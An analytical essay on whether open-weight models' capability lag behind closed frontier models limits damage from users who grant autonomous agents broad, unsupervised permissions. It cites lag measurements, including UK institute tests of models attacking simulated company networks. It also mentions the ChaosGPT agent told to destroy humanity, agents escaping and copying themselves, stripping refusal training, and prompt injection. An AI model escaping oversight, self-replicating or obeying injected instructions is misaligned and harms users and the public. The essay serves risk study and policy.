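# The open-weight capability lag as a buffer against reckless use of autonomous AI agents

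## What is the lag argument, and what must be true for it to work?

The open-weight capability lag is the time it takes a freely downloadable AI model to match a level of ability after the best closed models reach it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the lag at less than a year on prominent tests, and other recent measurements put it at a few months. Some people give AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, far more freedom than any careful organisation would. The lag argument is that if those people mostly use downloadable models, the most reckless uses of AI run on weaker systems than the careful uses do, so the damage should be smaller.

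### Models, agents and the companies that serve them

A large AI model consists mainly of its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a closed model is one whose weights stay private, so outsiders can reach it only through an interface the developer controls. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed, while the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba release open-weight models. "Open source" is a stricter label. TIME reported in 2024 that the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires developers to share the training data and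 code, which Meta did not do for its Llama models.

The frontier means the most capable models at a given date, and a provider is a company that serves its own closed model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Every request to a closed model passes through the provider's service, so the provider can watch for abuse, block requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. These measures, together with training a model to refuse harmful requests, are called safeguards, and most of them depend on controlling access. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies. The UK AI Security Institute points out that monitoring, automated filters and bans then no longer cover everyone, and that people who hold the weights can often reverse refusal training with little effort.

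Some people use open-weight models through an inference host, a company that runs models made by others and sells access to them, instead of downloading them, because the largest models need expensive hardware. A host can see its customers' requests much as a provider can, so the use of an open-weight model can still be monitored.

An agent is a model plus agent software, which connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line, stores its notes, and controls what it can access. The user chooses the permissions. A cautious user might require the agent to get approval before each payment or file deletion. Here, an incautious user is someone who grants broad permissions and then does little to monitor the agent, without necessarily wishing anyone harm.

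### Why the boldest user matters

In the spring of 2023, somebody set up an agent named ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, the agent planned to find the most destructive weapons available, ran a few Google searches, settled on an old Soviet nuclear bomb and posted a tweet about it. The newsletter treats the episode as a case of the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each take a dangerous step alone, and it takes only one of them to do it, whatever the rest think.

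The more people use AI agents, the more likely it is that at least one of them will be reckless. Suppose one user in a million would give an agent unrestricted access to money, accounts and servers and then stop watching. The chance that at least one user does this is about 0.1 per cent among a thousand users, 63 per cent among a million, and nearly 100 per cent among ten million. Even if better warnings halved the share of such users, the chance among ten million would still be above 99 per cent. The average user's caution is therefore a poor guide to the worst outcome, which depends on what the least cautious few do and how capable their agents are.

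The 2025 essay *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* observes that nearly all research on keeping AI under control assumes an operator who takes at least some baseline precautions. That is plausible for a large laboratory but much less so for everyone who can download an open-weight model. The lag argument is one of the few reasons for optimism that takes careless operators as its starting point.

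### The four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Providers restrain reckless use of their closed models.
2. Users who escape that restraint must run open-weight models.
3. Open-weight models are markedly weaker than the closed frontier.
4. Weaker agents do less damage.

It follows that the boldest delegation does less damage than it would if everyone had the frontier. Each step can fail separately.

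The lag argument requires providers of closed models to restrain careless use as well as malicious use. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) says that developers of closed models can "in theory" reduce, restrict or block access when faced with malicious use. That leaves open whether they can do so in practice, and it doesn't cover carelessness. Someone who gives an agent the passwords to a company's servers and leaves for the weekend hasn't asked for anything harmful, so a filter that looks for harmful requests won't stop them.

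The next step also assumes that reckless users must turn to open-weight models. A determined user might instead talk a closed model out of its refusals, get hold of stolen or leaked weights, or use a distilled model, one trained on the outputs of a stronger model. A more basic problem is that users have no reason to leave a closed model if its provider never restrains them. ChaosGPT, the best-known reckless agent of 2023, ran on a closed frontier model. Futurism traced it to an experimental project for making GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship, fully autonomous.

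The lag is a length of time, so it doesn't directly measure how much weaker open-weight models are. A few months can be a large or a small difference in ability, depending on how fast the field is moving. The arithmetic further down separates the length of the lag from the difference in ability.

Ability mainly limits the worst damage an agent can do. An agent that cannot break into a well-defended network will not do so, however many permissions its owner grants. A less competent agent may still cause more small accidents, such as deleting the wrong folder. The lag argument is about rare and very bad outcomes, so it can hold even if open-weight agents cause more of these small accidents. It also assumes that many weak agents together cannot do what one strong agent can.

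### The "normal technology" view of delegation

The lag argument fits within a wider position that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, its ability to change its surroundings. People who fear losing control over AI reason that power will grow with capability until humans can no longer hold the system back. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing without limit, but they hope to keep power from growing with it, because people decide how much authority to give AI systems.

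They expect people to hand over too little control to AI rather than too much, largely for commercial reasons. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to make business sense, so firms will keep humans in charge, and regulation will reinforce this. People will trust a system with consequential tasks only after it has proved itself in minor ones. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, which had a conservative safety culture, came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

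These pressures work on organisations such as Cruise, which had a licence to lose. A person running an agent on a spare computer has no licence, customers or board, and may find the agent's errors amusing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a control failure by a "relatively inconspicuous deployer" might lead to catastrophe, for instance if an agent escaped and copied itself. They treat this as a problem of misalignment, where a system acts against the intentions of its developer or user, and propose defences outside the model, such as hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity.

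The lag argument would give the normal technology view a second reply, which is that deployers whom no market disciplines also have the weaker models. The two people who proposed that view do not make this argument, and their later work suggests they would not want to rely on it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) puts the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. It adds that an attacker, unlike a firm, can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. It concludes that governments should focus on resilience, since a defence that depends on keeping capabilities scarce fails when a cheaper training method or a leak comes along.

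### Who has made the argument

The argument about reckless users is mostly implicit, and there seems to be no standard statement of its premises. The closest versions differ from it in instructive ways.

*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* criticises one version of the argument, which its writer heard from several researchers during a week at Constellation, a research centre, in August 2024. When asked why they worried so little about open models, they most commonly replied that the best models inside the laboratories would stay far enough ahead for any loss of control to show up there first, and that the world would then have time to deal with open models. This argument relies on early warning, so it would hold even if open-weight users were wildly reckless, provided that somebody noticed the danger in time and acted. The writer doubts that this would happen,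 because laboratories may keep quiet, researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as a serious warning, and one developer that keeps releasing models is enough to undo everyone else's restraint.

Elizabeth Seger of Demos, a British think tank, told TIME in 2024 that if the gap between open and closed models keeps widening, regulators need not worry so much about open models, because whatever happens will happen first with closed ones, which are easier to regulate. She added that a narrowing gap would reverse this advice. Developers have used similar reasoning when deciding what to release. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that OpenAI approved its open-weight model GPT-OSS partly because it was less capable than the best closed models, and argues against making that a rule.

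The version closest to the four premises comes from an unnamed reader commenting in a 2026 exchange on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter. The reader wrote that if an open-weight model in the class of OpenAI's Astra existed, people would deploy it "with essentially no sandboxing almost immediately", that is, without isolating it from systems it could harm. The reader also held that people already use open-weight models for deliberate hacking, and that only the models' weakness limits the damage. The comment treats this as grounds for alarm, because the protection ends when open-weight models catch up. Lambert replied that he had never thought the absolute frontier should be open.

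### Two conclusions that are easy to confuse

The premises support the relative conclusion that, at any given date, reckless users run weaker models than careful ones. People often mistake this for the absolute conclusion that reckless users' models are too weak to do grave harm. The absolute conclusion also depends on how capable today's open-weight models are relative to the danger threshold, the level of ability at which an unsupervised agent could cause serious harm beyond its own user.

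Either conclusion can be true without the other. In 2023 the absolute conclusion held for ChaosGPT, but not because of the lag. The agent ran on the strongest public model of its day and produced only a tweet, because the frontier itself was far below the threshold. Years of harmless experiments by bold users are therefore little evidence of whether the lag protects anyone. The opposite case is more worrying. Once both closed and open-weight models are above the threshold, the reckless user can do grave harm even with the weaker model.

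Seger's remark shows how one can be mistaken for the other. Seger says only that dangers appear "first" in closed models, so they could still appear in open-weight models later.

The relative conclusion has some value of its own, since careful people hold the better tools and can use them for defence. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner expects that a frontier model can, to some extent and in some cases, protect against anything less advanced. A stronger model can find a flaw in a hospital's software before a weaker one does, but somebody still has to install the fix.

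### The arithmetic of T + L

The distinction behind the formal version also comes from Toner's 2025 essay. She separates frontier targets, which concern whichever model is currently best, from fixed-capability targets, which concern a particular ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid. A fixed ability may be very expensive when a laboratory first develops it, but it gets cheaper quickly and spreads. The danger threshold is a fixed-capability target, while the relative conclusion is about the moving frontier.

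Let T be the date when the frontier crosses the danger threshold, and L the capability lag in months. If open-weight models follow the same path L months behind, they cross the threshold at T + L. Before T, nobody has a dangerous agent. Between T and T + L, only closed models are dangerous, so whatever restraint their providers exercise covers every dangerous model. After T + L, anyone can download a dangerous model.

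Suppose the frontier crosses in January 2027. Open-weight models then cross in May 2027 if the lag is 4 months, or in January 2028 if it is 12 months. In both cases, the relative conclusion remains true after open-weight models cross, for as long as the lag lasts. The absolute conclusion stops being true at that crossing, which a constant lag can only postpone.

Intuition about the effects of faster progress tends to be wrong. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, reports that from January 2026 open-weight models trailed by 4 months on average, and by 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and a gap of that size over 4 months implies progress of about 2 points a month. In general, the capability gap equals the pace of progress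 multiplied by the lag. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a danger threshold lies 24 points above today's frontier and that the pace doubles.

| Pace of the frontier | Lag | Capability gap | Frontier crosses after | Open-weight models cross after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a month | 4 months | 8 points | 12 months | 16 months |
| 2 points a month | 12 months | 24 points | 12 months | 24 months |
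| 4 points a month | 4 months | 16 points | 6 months | 10 months |
| 4 points a month | 12 months | 48 points | 6 months | 18 months |

Doubling the pace of progress doubles the capability gap, so open-weight models look further behind. This wider gap should not reassure anyone, because the delay between the two crossings stays at 4 or 12 months and both crossings come 6 months sooner.

The model is deliberately simple, and three of its simplifications matter. One is that it treats the lag as constant, which it may not be. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, interprets recent tests of hacking ability as a sign that the gap between the "controllable frontier" and the openly available one is shrinking. If the lag fell to zero, the relative conclusion would no longer hold.

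The threshold can also move, because it depends on how well defended the world is, and better security raises it. If defences improved as fast as open-weight models did, the models would never cross it. This is the hope behind what Toner calls an adaptation buffer, the limited period in which society knows what is coming and can prepare. Her argument concerns deliberate misuse. She says it does not cover the loss of control over AI systems, where she is much less confident that adapting over time will work. The incautious user falls between her two cases, because a person started the agent but did not intend an attack.

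L also differs between actors. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the delay as a random quantity for each actor. When a developer withholds a model, actor i waits a time T<sub>i</sub> for an adequate substitute. This time is exponentially distributed with rate λ<sub>i</sub>, so the average wait is 1/λ<sub>i</sub>. The rate combines every route to a substitute, including theft, leaks, distillation and a rival's release. With the paper's illustrative rates, sophisticated adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders wait 1.43 years. An adversary therefore has a 27 per cent chance of having a substitute after 4 months and a 61 per cent chance after 12, compared with 21 and 50 per cent for a defender.

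If a withheld model would give an actor useful capability q, and λ is the rate at which that actor finds a substitute, then releasing the model adds an expected q·e<sup>−λt</sup> to what the actor would have had anyway by time t. For the sophisticated adversary, the expected gain a year after the model was first ready is 39 per cent of q, because theft or a rival's model would often have met the need already. Commey sets λ near zero for opportunists, who don't look for substitutes, so release gives them almost all of q.

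Incautious users are like the opportunists in that hardly any of them will steal weights or run a distillation campaign to get a better assistant. The lag therefore restrains them more reliably than it restrains a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, which supports the argument. But because they rely on published models, the lag stops restraining them as soon as somebody publishes a good enough one.

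## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

How soon that happens depends on L, the capability lag. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 range from two to ten months, mostly because testers measured different things and counted the lag differently. General indices based on public tests give roughly two to six months, while private tests and long tasks tend to give longer lags. All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that at least some outsiders can use. The laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released, so open-weight models are further behind the strongest models that exist.

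### Counting back from a score

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and the release of the first closed model to reach the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score.

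By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. The best open-weight model falls one day further behind every day until a better one appears, and then the lag drops at once. A lag measured at release is therefore the shortest in the cycle, and the average lag is longer.

The gap in points on a given day is different from the lag in time. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points, while Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323. The gap in points can jump while the lag stays the same. On Epoch AI's general index, the leading closed models stood at 169 in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, November issue). Its release put every open-weight model about five points further from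 the top but didn't lengthen any model's lag, because each open-weight model still matched the same older closed model as before.

Testers can measure a lag only after open-weight models have caught up. Nobody knows yet how long Claude Fable 5.2 will stay ahead of all open-weight models, and the T + L calculation depends on that kind of figure. Past lags are evidence about it, but open-weight models could take longer to match an unusually large jump by a closed model than they took to match earlier jumps.

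### General ability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmark tests into one score. In October 2025 Epoch AI compared the record scores of open-weight and closed models since January 2023 and found an average lag of 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stayed level until OpenAI released o1-mini.

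Epoch AI calculated the four-month figure from May 2026 differently. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because index scores have some error, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and requiring them to have a strictly higher score would raise the average lag from four months to six.

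Epoch describes the four-month lag as slightly longer than the earlier estimate of three months. The method changed between the two estimates and the first had a wide interval, so the difference is poor evidence that the lag grew.

Raschka's figures for individual models fall in a similar range. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon Ergo 175 days. Ergo's weights came out on December 1, 2026, with a score that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June. By December 3, Ergo was 177 days behind, so users who wanted an American open-weight model were about three months further behind than those willing to run a Chinese one.

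The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a longer lag. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The evaluation covered nine benchmarks in five areas, Digital Today reported, and the model performed at about the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

Another 2026 comparison helps explain the difference. It covers 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with questions that are at least partly private. It measures the time from when a closed model first passes a given score, usually a multiple of 5 per cent, to when an open-weight model passes it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them 4.3 months later, in January 2025. From about 110 such measurements, the comparison estimates the current lag at 4 to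 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures how long open-weight models took to match particular landmark models. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and uses different benchmarks for each because developers exhaust old tests. Open-weight models took about 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which opened the reasoning era. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

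Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. The 4.8-month figure fits that pattern, but the six-month figure is a drop of less than a third, and three eras make a very short series. The release frequency they report may matter more for the lag argument. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 213 days in the first era. A four-month lag now spans two or three closed releases, up from less than one in the first era.

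### Hacking ability

The lag in cybersecurity matters more here than the lag in a field like mathematics, because an agent that can break into other people's computers can harm many people besides its owner. In its July 2026 study, the UK AI Security Institute measured the cybersecurity lag in two ways.

The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program, working out what compiled code does, or breaking encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex,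 both released in February. Clark puts the lag behind Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months.

DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. Clark interprets the same results less favourably, placing V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

The second kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated company network that the model must attack from start to finish without help. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps in sequence, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier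 in hacking even when new.

The institute treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges. When a model stalls on a range, testers also can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they show what an agent could do to a poorly guarded network.

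The two tests together gave a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in the institute's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This suggests the lag has narrowed, but the newer range is based on two models, and the institute says its testing probably understates their capabilities slightly because it made no special effort to get their best performance. The models GLM-5.2 caught up with also date from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in capability the institute has seen. The institute does not claim that open-weight models will match those jumps as quickly.

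The study gave every model the same number of tokens, so its lag figures don't account for price. At the developers' advertised rates, a full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost as much as about 70 V4-Pro runs. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

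Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", succeeding in three of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 followed with two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In July, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten runs, Forkast reported, but it reached only step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for American frontier models. The open-weight lag on this range was therefore under four months if measured by the first complete attack, though Kimi K3's average progress was still well short of the frontier. The average better predicts what one user's agent will do on one attempt. But the lag argument concerns the rare user whose agent succeeds, and with very many users, there will be one.

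In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry compared models on Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability. According to Mantell and Stewart, GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the two leading closed models scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Barry counted the lag of six to seven months back from October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for some weeks, whereas the UK institute measured the time between release dates. Those extra weeks account for part of the difference between the two results.

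Forecasts of the lag have been inaccurate. Axios reported that Anthropic expected another company to need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview's hacking ability, but GPT-5.5 came close within weeks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published, reports that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own by late September, about five months after Mythos Preview.

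| Measurement | What it covers | How it counts | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | Average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Daily average, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under a stricter rule) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | 9 benchmarks in 5 areas | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the frontier | About 8 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | Time between first closed and first open model past each mark | 4 to 6 months |
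| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | As above | 8 to 10 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Agent benchmarks | Time to match two chosen closed models | 4.8 and 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | Hacking | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | 70 narrow hacking tasks | Release to release | 4 to 5 months |
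| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Simulated networks | Release to release | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2, longer for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | GLM-5.3, counted back from October | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by December 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 by December 3 |

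### Why the figures disagree

Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look better than they are. If a benchmark's questions are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training data, which is known as contamination. A developer can also train a model on exercises that closely resemble the test. Either way, the score rises by more than the ability does. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and suspects that open-weight developers optimize more for the public ones.

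Everyday use gives a similar impression. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues selected, but they preferred Fable for their own work. They think this is partly because Anthropic's agent software is better and partly because it is easy to train models for public tests.

Private benchmarks have biases that can make the lag look longer. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside inference hosts, where a faulty set-up can lower scores without testers noticing. Closed developers have also had more access to some private tests. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the questions in the ARC reasoning tests pass through closed developers' own services whenever someone tests their models. The 8 to 10 month estimate may therefore be somewhat too long, and the 4 to 6 month estimate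 is probably too short.

The lag also depends on the length of the task. The UK institute found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long ones. The security company Irregular offers an explanation in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It thinks the best open-weight models have most of the basic knowledge but are less reliable: they lose track of what they are doing over a long operation, recover less well from setbacks and fail to turn partial progress into a finished attack. The gap in reliability may be shrinking. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on Irregular's CyScenarioBench. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since done so too.

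An agent that runs for days without supervision is almost by definition doing a long task, so the longer lags are more relevant to reckless users. For them, six to eight months seems a better guide than three or four.

Even within one field, whether an open-weight model lags the frontier can depend on the test. In Z.ai's own testing, GLM-5.3 took first place on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds and confirms flaws in source code, with 84.5 per cent against 83.8 for Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which measures how well it attacks hardened software, it scored 54.4 per cent against 78.0, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. An index that gave most weight to tests like CyberGym would therefore show a much shorter lag than one built mainly on tests like ExploitBench.

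An estimate based on a single benchmark can also be very uncertain. CAISI based its preliminary estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability only on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks, and gave that estimate a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models.

It is harder to tell whether the lag is growing or shrinking than to estimate its size, and the data do not yet support a confident forecast either way. The UK institute's figures suggest that the lag in hacking is shrinking, and Cloutier and colleagues see the same in general ability. In the 17-benchmark comparison, however, the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. Open-weight releases come in bursts, so a trend line depends heavily on whether it ends just before or just after one.

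### The one-year lag

The lag of a year or more that people still quote is out of date for the best open-weight models. It was reasonable when Epoch AI published it in 2024, as DeepSeek-V2 had just taken 14 months to match GPT-4. The current results closest to that figure are the 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects the group's findings, reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, and a year or less for models that fit on consumer hardware.

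The old figure is still useful as a warning about averages. A landmark closed model can hold its lead for much longer than the typical lag, as GPT-4 did, and open-weight models can catch up for a while, as Llama 3.1-405B did a few months later. An organisation that planned around Epoch's three-month average would have underestimated the lag in the first case and overestimated it in the second.

### Models that the public cannot use

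All the lags above start on the day a closed model became available to somebody outside the company, but the model existed before that. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also consider the case in which Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5. Adding this delay to the published lag gives the lag behind the internal frontier. If the mid-February date is right, Amazon Ergo was about 291 days (nine and a half months) behind on December 3, rather than 177. For GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2, the same calculation raises the lag from 14 months to about 21.

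Leading laboratories sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, either never releasing them or offering them to only a few customers. Epoch AI lists this among the reasons its figure may be too low, and Raschka adds the same caution to his. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Nobody has published a measurement of how many months ahead these models are, so only a lower bound on the lag behind the internal frontier can be given reliably.

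The right lag to use depends on the version of the argument. The relative conclusion, about reckless and careful users, calls for the published lag because it compares two groups of customers, who can use only the models available to them. The early-warning version depends on the internal lag, which is longer, but the extra months help outsiders only if the laboratory shares what it has learned or lets defenders use the model.

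Withholding models also makes the published lag harder to interpret. If the closed laboratories stopped releasing stronger models for a year while open-weight developers kept improving theirs at the usual pace, open-weight models would catch up with the public frontier. The published lag would fall to zero, though the internal lag might be growing. The laboratories' caution would then have left reckless users with agents as capable as any available outside the laboratories.

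## Which models do the least cautious users run?

The lag protects people only if the least cautious users run the weaker open-weight models. By late 2026, closed American models handled only a small share of the recorded traffic from two popular personal agents. But in most of the accidents that made the news, the agent was running Claude, a closed model. Careless users can use closed models as easily as anyone else, and those who choose an open-weight model often do so because of its price.

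### Agents that people install themselves

OpenClaw is open-source agent software that people install on their own computers. It connects to messaging apps and can run commands, browse the web, manage files and send emails for its owner. Incautious users skip the precautions that Béchard (2026) recommends in *OpenClaw*, which are to treat the agent like a new employee and give it minimum permissions, clear rules and close supervision until the owner trusts it.

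Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, does similar work. It keeps running between conversations, remembers earlier sessions and can start jobs on a schedule. Nous Research's *User stories* collects 395 accounts of what people do with it. In one of them, the agent built a home security system for the user's grandfather, with panic buttons in the bedroom and at the bottom of the stairs. These testimonials give a sense of how much people delegate, but they can't replace a survey of which models people use.

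Open-source agent software doesn't have to run an open-weight model. OpenClaw works with Claude, a model on the owner's graphics card, and hundreds of others, and the owner chooses the default. OpenClaw's *FAQ* recommends the strongest latest-generation model available, especially for agents that use tools or read material from strangers. The main reason is that weaker models are more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them. OpenClaw's *Models CLI* gives the same advice and suggests cheaper models for low-stakes chat.

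The software also makes closed models convenient. All eight of its built-in shortcuts, including "opus", "gpt" and "gemini", select models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The advice is sensible for the owner, but it weakens the lag argument, because an owner who follows it and ignores every other precaution ends up with a frontier model that has very broad permissions.

Owners who want to keep everything at home have to use much smaller models. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends a model with 9 or 12 billion parameters for a graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory, and one with 27 billion for a card with at least 24 gigabytes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a popular open-weight model, has 552 billion parameters, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. Even at four bits per parameter, its weights would need about 276 gigabytes. Most of the lag figures above concern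 the best open-weight models, which few people can run at home. Epoch AI's figure of a year or less for models that fit on consumer hardware is a better guide for these users.

### Traffic by model

The most detailed public figures come from OpenRouter, which gives customers access to hundreds of closed and open-weight models through one account. For each application, it ranks models by the number of tokens they process. OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* (2026) covers a month of use up to May 2026. The two later rankings, OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* and *Hermes Agent*, are undated but include a model that DeepSeek released on October 17, 2026.

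The shares below come from adding up the listed models. The last column covers models whose weights may or may not be public, such as Step 5 Preview from the Chinese developer StepFun.

| Application and date | Tokens counted | Closed US models | Open-weight models | Status unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, May 2026 | 7.8 trillion (top 20 models) | 35% | At least 27% | 38% |
| OpenClaw, late 2026 | 8.5 trillion (top 10 models) | 1.5% | At least 46% | 52% |
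| Hermes Agent, late 2026 | 42.3 trillion (top 10 models) | 7% | At least 69% | 24% |

Closed models had 37 per cent of the top ten's traffic in May, so the shorter list doesn't explain the fall in OpenClaw's closed share. The late-2026 shares could still be too low, because they leave out the many models outside the top ten. If all the traffic outside the top ten went to closed American models, their share would be 20 per cent for OpenClaw and 31 per cent for Hermes Agent.

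Most of these users aren't running the best open-weight models either. The top six models for Hermes Agent all have "Flash", "Mini" or "Preview" in their names, and developers usually give the first two labels to smaller, cheaper versions. GLM 5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index in October, but it handled only 164 billion of OpenClaw's tokens, against 523 billion for GLM 5.3 Flash. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led the open-weight models in Raschka's comparison, is in neither top ten. The typical user of a personal agent is therefore probably running a model further behind the frontier than the published lags suggest.

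So far this favours the lag argument, but token counts give a lot of weight to cheap models, which people can afford to run all day. If every token in the May ranking had cost the advertised input price, closed models would have earned about 79 per cent of the money from 35 per cent of the traffic, and Claude alone about 76 per cent of the money. This is a rough estimate, since it ignores discounts and the higher price of output, and treats the one model with no listed price as free. Still, it suggests that OpenClaw users paid for closed models when they thought a task was worth it.

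OpenRouter's figures also leave out a lot of use, because they cover only traffic that passes through OpenRouter from public applications that have agreed to tracking (Smith, 2026, *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?*). OpenClaw's set-up program lets owners sign in directly with Anthropic or OpenAI, and the ranking omits those owners, which makes the closed share look too small. It also omits people who run models on their own computers, which makes the closed share look too large. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls personal agents a kind of "dark matter" in the use of open models.

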